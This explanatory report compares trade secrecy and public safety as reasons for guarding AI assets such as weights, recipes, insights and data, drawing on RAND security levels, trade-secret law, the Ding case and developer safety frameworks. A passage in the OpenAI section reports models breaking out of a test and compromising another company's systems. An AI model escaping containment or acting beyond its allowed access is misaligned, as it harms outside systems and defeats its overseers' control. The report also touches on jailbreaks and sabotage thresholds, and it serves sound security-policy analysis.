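# Trade secrecy and public safety as reasons for protecting AI assets

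## What AI developers protect and why

AI developers are the companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Like other technology companies, they protect some secrets more than others. An asset is anything a developer holds whose loss or leak would matter, such as trained models, the methods and code behind them, data, test results and plans. Developers guard these assets partly to stay ahead of rivals and partly to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Both aims often require the same security measures, but each implies a different order of priority among the assets. A firm that thinks only of its rivals may guard next year's prices more closely than an old model that could still help someone make a weapon.

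### The assets and what a thief gains

Most large developers hold something under each of these headings:

- Weights of current models. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run and alter it. A thief gets the product that the firm sells.
- Weights of unreleased models, which a firm is still testing or uses only in-house. A thief gets abilities that nobody outside the firm has yet. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that security for such models lags behind what the models can do.
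- Weights of retired models. A thief gets little that customers would still pay for, but the model can do everything it could do on its last day of service.
- Algorithmic insights, meaning techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build or run. A thief learns how to build better models.
- Source code. A thief gets those techniques in working form and skips the months of writing and debugging.
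- Training data. A thief gets the fruits of collecting, cleaning and labelling it.
- Safety test results. A thief learns which harmful tasks a model can do and where its safeguards give way. Such results tell the next attacker where to aim, as Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, point out.
- Business plans. A rival who reads them can undercut a price or beat a launch date.
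- User data. A thief gets people's conversations and account details, which are useful for fraud and blackmail.

The US research organisation RAND interviewed more than thirty experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It studied only weights because, it argued, they condense everything expensive about a model into one file. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Reproducing such weights would require the computing power, the data and the methods. A thief would need only the model's architecture, which might be deducible from the weights, and computers to run it, at an estimated cost in 2024 of under half a cent for about 750 words. The thief would also escape the monitoring and restrictions that the developer imposes on its customers. A leak is also irreversible, and RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two,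 in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of weights that the developer has itself published.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from RAND, compares stealing a model's weights with stealing the insights used to build it. Stolen weights give the thief a working model immediately, but only one, and it becomes outdated. A stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the computers, data and engineers to use it. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen that technique before it was published would have gained no working model, only an advantage in building each later generation. That advantage can be large,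 since between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

Insights are also much harder to protect than weights. A firm can keep its weights, which fill terabytes, on a few servers, but an insight may fit into a few sentences and is stored in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that even a breakthrough on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through a conversation at a party.

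Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, who work at Intel, sort AI assets into eight types and call the dataset, rather than the weights, the most critical and sensitive. RAND thought training data harder to protect than weights and less worth the effort, since developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from suppliers who can also sell it to others. The Intel researchers and RAND disagree less than it seems, because RAND considered only theft, copying and mimicry, while the Intel researchers also consider tampering. Someone who can alter the training data can influence the resulting model. A classification of AI assets should treat tampering and theft separately, because a public dataset may need strong protection against tampering but no secrecy.

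### Protection tiers and the price of the top one

A protection tier is a class of assets that all receive the same level of security. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft prepared with security staff from leading developers, gives an example. Its design puts sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, smaller "weight enclaves" contain the machines that handle the weights of the most capable models. Only tested and signed code runs in the enclaves, and a physical cap on outgoing bandwidth slows any attempt to copy out a very large file. Research that does not touch those weights runs in the wider network, under looser rules. The draft also grades staff on five levels of sensitivity. The lowest level requires only baseline checks and a standard non-disclosure agreement. At the top two, the firm interviews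 the employee and the employee's references, and only people at the fifth level may enter the protected rooms without an escort.

The "SL5" in the draft's title comes from RAND's 2024 report, which defined five security levels by the kind of attacker a system at each level can probably keep out. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 has all the defences of SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
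|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy opening | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and the firm's own insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million (insiders have less money and more access) |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
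| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

No firm can protect all its assets at the top tier, SL5. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach it, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* still places leading developers' best current practice below it. Thiergart and colleagues aim to reach SL5 in 2028 or 2029. Much of what they ask for, such as shielded buildings and chips with built-in protections, takes years to plan and procure.

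Strong security is expensive, and it also slows research, especially when the asset is an idea. At the highest level that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe for insights, researchers may work on them only in approved places, travel under restrictions and perhaps live on site, and nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive projects at once. AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several projects, which this last rule makes harder. For weights, some of the experts whom RAND consulted wanted to cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others called that unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. A model on a fully isolated network also cannot answer customers, and RAND thought that serving customers at SL5 would take further research and development.

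Each extra check on staff also shrinks the pool of people who can do the job, and few specialists could run the security to begin with. Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, told the technology news site VentureBeat in 2023 that AI security experts did not exist, so he looked for very good security engineers who could learn fast.

Experts agree about the lower security levels but much less about how much protection the higher ones provide. Some of RAND's interviewees believed that SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. In practice, a firm has to protect different assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that protects its weights at the fourth level and its insights at the second, because it thinks thieves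 are more likely to target the weights.

### Who is hurt if this leaks?

A firm that can't give every asset its best security needs to know why it is protecting each one. The reason usually depends on who a leak would hurt. It is commercial if the leak would hurt the firm, and public safety if it would hurt people outside the firm.

If a rival learns that a firm plans to cut prices in the spring, the rival can cut first and the firm loses sales. The firm therefore has good reason to keep the plan secret, and if it takes reasonable steps to do so, the law may protect the plan as a trade secret. But a leak would not endanger anyone outside the firm, and customers might even benefit.

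If a model could help make weapons, protecting its weights is a matter of public safety as well as trade secrecy. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A developer can enforce such safeguards while it runs the model on its own machines, but a thief with the weights can run the model without them. The victims of an attack would mostly be people who had never dealt with the developer, and its lost sales would be a small part of the damage. Developers acknowledge this in their published safety policies. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, they commit to guarding weights against more sophisticated thieves as a model's capabilities become more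 worrying.

The reason for protecting AI assets also affects who should have a say in their security. RAND observed that developers had always had a commercial motive to secure their models, and that the public's interest came later, as the possible dangers grew. A firm that risks only its own money can reasonably choose its own level of security and keep the details to itself. Once other people bear the risk, one security team's odd view of the threat can harm people far beyond the firm. RAND offered its security levels partly so that policymakers and developers could discuss security in shared terms. The firm may also have too little reason to pay for the security the public needs. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls for public investment in security measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially.

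Developers protect many assets for both commercial and safety reasons, though not in equal measure. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that when an insight that improves models across the board spreads, it will usually hurt the firm that found it, while its effect on society is open to dispute. A technique that makes weapons easier to make is a clearer danger to the public. Some techniques of this kind are cheap to apply to a finished model, so an individual could use one on a model that anyone can download.

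Clinton's interview shows that both reasons can apply to the same asset, a model's weights. Anthropic had about 300 employees at the time and had raised more than $7 billion. Clinton said he spent almost half his time thinking about how to protect the weights of Claude, the company's model. He knew that some people attributed this to the value of the intellectual property, but he said Anthropic was much more concerned with non-proliferation, meaning keeping a powerful technology away from people who would misuse it.

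Outsiders could not have checked that by looking at the security, since a firm that cared only about its investment would have guarded the same file. Sella Nevo, one of the RAND researchers, told VentureBeat that the biggest worry was what models might do within a couple of years, more than what they could already do. So in 2023 a leak would have caused an immediate commercial loss, while most of the public danger still lay ahead. William Falcon, who ran the AI company Lightning AI, objected that it was already too late to worry about leaks, because open models were free to download and catching up quickly. His objection applies mainly to public safety, because if anyone can already download models with the dangerous abilities, one more leak adds little danger, however much money the firm loses.

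### Privacy and the interests of states

Neither trade secrecy nor public safety fully explains why user data needs protection. A leaked conversation about someone's illness may be of no use to a rival, and although it harms someone outside the firm, as a threat to public safety would, it doesn't help anyone build a weapon. The harm falls on the people the data describes, and privacy law sets many of the firm's duties to them regardless of how much the firm values the data.

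States have a fourth interest, which is to keep their own industry and military ahead. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay on security at AI developers, warns that American companies with weak security are in effect building advanced AI for the Chinese Communist Party. It also gives preventing catastrophes as a reason to secure weights. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme to protect "America's strategic AI assets".

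Developers cannot keep a model's outputs secret, but Thiergart and colleagues still count them among the critical assets because a rival can use them to train its own model, a method known as distillation. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports growing worry among American companies and officials that foreign competitors are building cheaper models this way.

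Writers on AI often use "national security" to mean either public safety or national advantage, but a leak can affect one without affecting the other. If the weights of an ordinary coding model leak from one Californian company to another, the first company loses a great deal, but the United States keeps its lead. If they leak to a company in China, that lead shrinks, even if nobody ever uses the model to hurt anyone.

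## Ranking assets by commercial value

The commercial ranking orders a firm's assets by how much the firm would lose if each one leaked. To build it, the firm needs to know which assets it could defend in court and how much each would be worth to a rival. Trade secret law helps only with the first of these. Information either qualifies as a trade secret or doesn't, so next month's price list can have the same legal status as the weights of the firm's best model.

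### The legal test for a trade secret

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue in federal court when someone misappropriates its trade secrets. The U.S. Code (2021) defines "trade secret", and prosecutors use the same definition in criminal cases. The European Union's definition is in *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the Trade Secrets Directive. The two definitions are worded differently but have the same three elements.

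| Element | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | People who could profit from the information don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means | People who normally deal with such information don't generally know it and can't readily get it |
| Value | The information has independent economic value, actual or potential, because it is secret | The information has commercial value because it is secret |
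| Protection | The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret | Whoever lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps, under the circumstances, to keep it secret |

Many employees can know a trade secret, as long as outsiders who could use it do not. A collection can also be a trade secret even if its parts are not secret. Gatto and Walter's *Can You Keep (an AI) Secret?* cites *United States v. Nosal* (2016), in which an appeals court held that a database assembled from public sources was a trade secret. By the same reasoning, a developer's selected and cleaned training set could qualify even if every document in it is on the web.

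To count as a trade secret, information must be valuable because it is secret. A data centre is worth a great deal, but it would keep almost all of that value if its address were published. The American definition also covers potential value, so a firm need not be earning anything from the information yet.

What counts as reasonable protection depends on the circumstances. Firms usually point to confidentiality agreements, limits on access and labels on documents. Gatto and Walter warn that employees may put a secret's legal status at risk by pasting source code or strategy papers into another company's AI tool, if that company can keep or reuse what users enter.

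Even a valid trade secret doesn't give its owner a monopoly. A summary of the directive by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, lists independent discovery among the lawful ways to acquire one, along with studying or testing a product that is on public sale. American law also lets people take apart a product they bought fairly. So what an AI model shows its users is typically not a secret, but its internal workings may be. Distillation falls between the two. Gatto and Walter treat it as the basis for a new kind of misappropriation claim, and the line between misappropriation and permitted study is still unsettled.

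### Five assets under the test

Model weights easily meet the test for a trade secret if the firm has kept them to itself. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that for many providers the trained model is the entire product. Protection is probably the weakest element, because developers often run their models on rented machines in other companies' data centres, where they control the software but not the hardware. A firm in that position would want to be able to show a court how its contracts and technical safeguards addressed the risk. Weights that a firm has posted for anyone to download fail the test because they are not secret, regardless of their value or protection.

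A training recipe, meaning the settings, methods and order of steps that produce a model, can also be a trade secret. Gatto and Walter's examples include learning-rate schedules, which control how strongly a model adjusts at each stage of training, and proprietary reinforcement learning techniques. The owner must choose between secrecy and a patent, because the US patent office normally publishes an application within 18 months, and its contents are then no longer secret.

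Product roadmaps and customer lists are ordinary business secrets. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Trade Secrets* includes customer lists, marketing strategies and pricing information among its typical examples. A roadmap loses its secrecy item by item as the firm announces its products. Rivals may know many of the names on a customer list, but the complete list, with contacts, spending and renewal dates, can still be secret.

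A list of failed experiments is the hardest case of the five. No product depends on it, and the firm may think of it as waste. But a rival who read it could avoid paying for the same failures, so the firm has a commercial reason to keep it private. The American phrase "actual or potential" seems wide enough to cover that kind of value. The firm may find it harder to show that it protected the list, because records of failures are often scattered through notebooks and chat threads that nobody thought to restrict.

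### Putting the assets in order

Since the legal test can't say which of two trade secrets matters more, the firm has to ask some further questions about each asset:

- How much time and money would a rival save by having it?
- How long would the rival's advantage last?
- Could the rival find the same thing independently, and how soon?

For a developer that sells access to its best model, the answers might look like this, with the most valuable assets at the top.

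| Asset | What a rival would save | How long it would help | Could the rival find it independently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the current model | The whole cost of training | Until better models replace it | Not the same weights, but perhaps a model as good |
| Training recipe | Part of the cost of every later model | Possibly several generations | Often, given time and enough experiments |
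| Customer list | Months of sales research | A year or two, as contracts change | Partly |
| Product roadmap | Guesswork about prices and launches | Until the launch | Only when the firm announces it |
| Failed experiments | The cost of repeating them | Until the field moves on to other methods | Yes, by failing in the same way |

The order varies by firm. The top two could change places depending on which rival the firm is worried about. A start-up without much computing power would gain most from finished weights, while a large competitor with a good model of its own might prefer the recipe. A firm with only three big clients would worry less about its customer list, because everyone in the industry can probably name them. A firm about to launch a surprise product might briefly value its roadmap above everything except the weights.

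Estimates of what a rival would save are easy to dispute, but a theft sometimes provides evidence. The Ninth Circuit's *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026), a case outside AI, describes how people with Comet's stolen files produced complete designs and a development plan for XP's new product lines in nine days. The court nonetheless ordered a new trial because of a problem with the jury instructions.

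### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The best-documented AI case, that of Linwei Ding, did not involve weights or training recipes. Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer working on its supercomputing data centres. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied material from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. The government counted 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

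According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the trade secrets in the case described the hardware and software Google uses to train and run large models. They covered Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) explains that Google hoped some of the chip designs would give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia.

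While still working at Google, Ding founded a company in China and told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputer. Google learned of the company after he presented it at a conference in China in late 2023, and cut off his access.

Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024. Their expanded indictment of February 2025 sorted the secrets into seven categories and brought one count of theft of trade secrets and one of economic espionage for each. Economic espionage also requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

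At the trial in January 2026, Ding's lawyers argued that the documents failed every element of the legal test. They said that Google had already disclosed some of the technology in patents and that more than 160,000 of its employees could open many of the files. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) quotes one of the lawyers, Lora Krsulich, comparing the documents to single pieces of a complex puzzle. Krsulich argued that the value came from the billions Google had spent on infrastructure, which nobody could copy into a notes application. *Google's Allegedly Stolen AI Secrets Not Valuable, Jury Told* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that a defence expert also testified that the files had minimal value to competitors.

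The prosecution answered that the files would save a rival work. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that a prosecutor cited expert testimony that they would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a machine that had taken Google more than ten years to build. Both sides could be partly right, because designs save a great deal of work for someone who can afford to build the machine but much less for someone who can't.

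The jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts, but it found 97 of the 112 alleged trade secrets unproven, according to a defence motion quoted in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026). That would leave fifteen.

In August 2026 the judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and let the seven theft convictions stand. The problem was that prosecutors had built the theft case on the uploads of 2022 and 2023, but their evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from the following autumn. Chhabria also found no sign that Ding meant to hand trade secrets to anyone in the Chinese government, according to MLex's summary of the ruling, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). But he had earlier described as overwhelming the evidence that Ding meant to benefit himself and his company.

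On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Theft of trade secrets carries a maximum of ten years per count. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) also reports two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing. In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with him, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

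The theft convictions rest on commercial harm. The prosecution did not have to show that the files could endanger anyone, although officials spoke of national security when they announced the verdict, and the judge threw out the counts that depended on a benefit to China. The case is therefore evidence that infrastructure designs belong high in a commercial ranking, but it does not help place them in a ranking by danger.

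### When the secret leaves in someone's head

Ding copied files, which left a trail. A firm has a harder time in court when a former employee takes knowledge to a new job. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI for allegedly poaching its staff and encouraging them to bring confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had not plausibly alleged misconduct by OpenAI itself. She dismissed it again in June, without permission to amend the complaint. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that she did so because asking new employees to talk about their past work does not amount to encouraging them to steal trade secrets.

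The ruling matters most for algorithmic insights. A firm may be right to rank an insight near the top for commercial value and still have little hope of winning a lawsuit if a departing researcher explains it to a new employer. Limiting who learns such secrets probably protects them better than the threat of a suit. The ranking shouldn't change, since a leak would cost the firm just as much whether or not it could win in court.

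### Marking too much and stopping too soon

Firms that build a commercial ranking with a lawsuit in mind tend to mark everything confidential, because each label takes almost no effort and looks like a reasonable step. Once every file has the same label, employees can't tell which ones need care. The labels may not persuade a jury either. At Ding's trial, Krsulich said that Google had labelled an image of a cartoon "Confidential", while other documents at issue had no confidentiality notice. Another defence lawyer, Grant Fondo, told the jury that nobody at Google seemed to know what the system was.

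The convictions suggest that messy labelling doesn't necessarily prevent a conviction. It is unclear whether it contributed to the prosecution's failure to prove any of the other 97 secrets. A firm can check for the problem before any trial. If lunch menus carry the same label as chip designs, if staff can't explain the difference between two labels, or if a stricter label doesn't reduce the number of people who can open a file, then the labels aren't much use. It's better to reserve the strictest label for assets near the top of the ranking, and to make sure that fewer people can open them.

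Another mistake is to drop protection when a product stops selling. Its files no longer bring in revenue, so someone moves them to cheaper storage with looser access. That may be fine for an old price list, but the training recipe behind a discontinued model can still be valuable because the model's successor may still use most of it. If the firm stops taking reasonable steps to protect the recipe and it gets out, the firm can't make it secret again. Warning signs include access lists that nobody has reviewed since the product was discontinued, old copies at suppliers whose confidentiality agreements have expired, and files with no named owner.

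Discontinued products could also complicate criminal cases. Under the U.S. Code's *Theft of trade secrets*, the stolen secret must relate to a product or service used, or intended for use, in commerce. A thief who took an abandoned product's files might argue that the files no longer related to one. Prosecutors could answer this more easily if the firm could show which current or planned products relied on the same information. When ranking assets, the firm should also consider how long the information will stay useful to a rival, which may be much longer than the product stays on sale.

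### Dangers that trade secret law ignores

None of the three elements of the test concerns harm to the public. Suppose a developer's testers compile a set of prompts that makes a withdrawn model explain how to produce a toxin. No rival would pay for the list, and the firm has no plans for the model. Because the list has no actual or potential economic value, it isn't a trade secret, even if the firm guards it carefully and a poisoner would find it useful. It would come last in a purely commercial ranking, or not appear at all.

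Publication has a similar effect. If someone posts a secret online and it becomes generally known, trade secret protection ends, even if the contents are still just as harmful. The firm may still be able to sue whoever leaked it, but it can't use trade secret law to make the information secret again.

The criminal offence of trade secret theft also requires the thief to intend to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner. That fits an engineer with a start-up, as in Ding's case. It fits less well if someone steals weights to attack people, or releases them because they believe all models should be free. The offence was not written for that kind of theft, though prosecutors might find an economic benefit or turn to other laws, such as those against computer intrusion.

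Trade secret law also does not prevent a dangerous technique from spreading by honest means. If one developer keeps a technique secret because it makes weapons easier to build, another company may still discover it independently, use it and publish it without breaking that law.

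## Ranking assets by the harm their leak could cause

The hazard ranking orders a firm's assets by the harm their leak could do to people outside the firm. The firm's own losses don't count, so next year's prices fall to the bottom, while a file that no rival would pay for may come near the top. To place an asset, a firm can work through five questions:

1. What harm could follow from a leak?
2. Who would do that harm, and could they use the asset?
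3. How much would the asset add to what those people already have?
4. Could the firm undo the leak?
5. Could defenders adapt in time?

### Answering the questions

The firm has to name specific harms, because it can't compare vague ones, and decide how serious a harm must be to count. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

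The people who could do the most harm with an asset may not be those most able to steal it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes security for a model that might help people with basic scientific training make weapons. The company left out attacks by states that target it specifically, because it expected tests to confirm that the model would add little to what such states could already do. But a state could steal weights it doesn't need and then sell or publish them. A firm should therefore consider both who could steal an asset and who might end up with it.

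An asset's marginal hazard is the harm its leak would add to what is already possible with public models and information. Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly chance of an attack killing 10,000 people is 1 in 1,000, and that leaked weights would raise it to 3 in 1,000. The leak adds 2 in 1,000, or 20 expected deaths a year. If a free model of similar ability has already raised the chance to 2.8 in 1,000, the same leak adds only 2 expected deaths a year. Real estimates are far too rough for this arithmetic, but the example shows how an unchanged asset can move down the ranking when a similar model becomes freely available.

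Developers often use an older baseline. OpenAI measures a model's help to would-be weapon makers against the tools available in 2021. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses as its baseline a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date helps a firm notice that models in general have become dangerous, since each new model might otherwise look harmless next to the one before. To rank leaks, though, the firm needs a current baseline, or it will spend heavily on guarding abilities already found in models that anyone can download.

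Marginal reasoning is weak when several developers each lose a similar model, because each can argue that its leak added little to the others. Anthropic and OpenAI both limit their use of such arguments. Anthropic requires approval from its board and from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, when such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. OpenAI allows itself to relax safeguards only after confirming that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protections. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

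Nobody can recall copied weights or an idea that has spread, but a firm can cancel leaked passwords and repair some weaknesses. When someone finds a new jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, Anthropic aims to strengthen its defences within days or weeks. Such fixes work only for copies of the model that the firm still controls.

Defenders can adapt to some harms much faster than others. Software makers can often fix a flaw soon after learning of it, though many users install the fix late. A vaccine against a new virus takes longer to develop and distribute.

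The answers allow only a rough ranking. A firm can group its assets by the worst harm a plausible actor could do with them and by how much each asset would add to that actor's ability to do it, then move an asset up if its leak would be permanent and defenders would be slow to respond. When tests are inconclusive, developers have tended to assume the worse answer, as Anthropic did when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

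### Two assets compared

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, shows how the questions apply to a set of weights. The main harm from a leak would be cyberattacks on well-protected systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took effect when the browser opened a file. The attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself. Criminals who lack expert hackers would probably gain most. Intelligence agencies already employ such experts but could use the model to work faster.

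A leak of Astra's weights would let criminals do much more than they can as customers. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, and the model refused 91.5% of them in tests with jailbreaks. The company also monitors customers and limits access to the most advanced cyber functions. A thief with the weights would escape the monitoring and could train the model to stop refusing.

The leak would be permanent, but defenders could partly adapt by using similar models to find and fix flaws before attackers do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a brief period in which AI can give defenders a meaningful but potentially temporary advantage. A leak would shorten that period, so Astra's weights belong near the top of the ranking for now. They should move down as defenders fix more flaws and comparable free models appear.

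Suppose a developer finds a cheap method for fine-tuning an open-weight model to be much better at troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. If the method leaked, the harm would be a biological attack, probably by a small group with some scientific training. The experts Anthropic consulted thought AI would contribute mostly by helping people through long, failure-prone processes, rather than by supplying single facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. This method would make a model better at helping with those processes.

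The harm from leaking the method depends on the free models it could be used on. If they are still far too weak to help with a biological attack, the method may not matter yet, but if they are nearly good enough, it could make them capable of helping. Nobody could withdraw the leaked method or the free models, and defences against such an attack take a long time to prepare. The method could rank as high as Astra's weights, even though few rivals would pay for it.

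### Anthropic's thresholds

The large developers have published frameworks that tie security to what a model can do. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 8, 2026, has four thresholds. For each, the company lists its own plans separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table shows the parts relevant to security.

| What the model could do | What Anthropic plans | What it recommends for the industry |
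|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep its "ASL-3" protections or better ones | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| Replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
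| Carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, and on how it monitors them | Limits on what models can reach, code review and monitoring |
| Automate AI research, or dramatically speed it up | Fund ambitious security research, and log and analyse all critical development work | Security roughly at SL4, plus controls on all insiders, including the chief executive |

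Anthropic first used AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for Claude Opus 4, as part of a set of more than 100 new security controls. An employee who wants access to the model's weights needs a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. The company also began limiting the flow of data out of the systems that hold the weights.

Anthropic's protections are meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees, but not a state that targets the company specifically or insiders who can get access to systems that process the weights. SL4, by contrast, should keep out leading state-backed groups. So for a model that could help develop new weapons, Anthropic promises less security than it thinks the industry needs.

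This split is new. The first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. It still commits to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make a strong case for safety.

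Anthropic considers the research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A doubling in the pace of AI progress, observed or expected, would also meet the threshold if automation plausibly caused much of the increase. The company revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, and admits it has found the threshold hard to define. By April, Anthropic had launched the security research projects it plans for this threshold.

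Under the policy, the leading developers would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights if a credible safety regime bound them all. A rival that stole a model and guarded it just as well would add little danger to the public. The theft would still cost the model's owner a great deal of money, so no commercial ranking would exempt rivals in this way.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

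OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, with two thresholds for each. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat. At High, OpenAI requires security measures such as encryption, strictly limited access and outside audits, but it doesn't specify how capable an attacker these measures must stop. At Critical, it requires further development to stop until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

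Astra was the first model to test that rule. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyberattack capabilities. The company strengthened the encryption and protection of the weights, isolated its testing environments and paused any work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new standard.

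OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the wider changes as costly and a source of long research delays. Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. The changes were only partly meant to prevent theft. OpenAI's models had recently broken out of a test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, so many of the new controls were meant to contain the models.

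Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale more directly. In 2025, its *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended roughly SL2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. It therefore placed automated research above help with weapons, while Anthropic recommends SL4 for both automated research and help with new weapons.

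These frameworks are much less useful for ranking assets other than weights. DeepMind's security levels concerned the theft of weights. Anthropic protects its other intellectual property and its customers' data through its general security programme, outside the ASL-3 standard. OpenAI names training data and customer data as critical assets alongside weights, but it doesn't assign them levels based on the harm a leak could cause. A firm therefore has to decide for itself how to rank a dangerous method.

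### Why algorithmic insights are hard to place

An insight does no harm until someone builds something with it, and the result depends on who that is. For their report on protecting insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted twenty experts in AI research, safety, hardware and security. Ten came to a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten contributed separately. The report describes any insight by six properties:

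- Size and complexity: could someone memorise it, or explain it in a few sentences?
- Access: how many employees need it for their work?
- Medium and location: is it in code, in documents or only in people's heads?
- Observability: could an outsider work it out from how the model behaves?
- Transferability: does it work on other models, chips and tasks?
- Shelf life: how soon will others discover it, or replace it with something better?

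Size, access, medium and observability indicate how easily an insight could leak, while transferability and shelf life affect its value to a thief. None of the six indicates how dangerous the insight is, a judgement RAND deliberately leaves to developers. RAND also found no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to protect.

Narrow insights are fairly easy to judge, since a technique that improves medical reasoning obviously has different effects from one that makes weapons easier to build. People disagree about whether society gains or loses from the spread of techniques that improve AI generally, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the answer may change as AI develops.

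People who favour letting such insights spread can point out that most uses of better AI are harmless or helpful. More doctors, scientists and small companies can use models when they are cheaper, and so can defenders. Outside researchers can also study a published technique and build on it. If others would soon discover a technique anyway, keeping it secret delays these benefits without preventing much harm.

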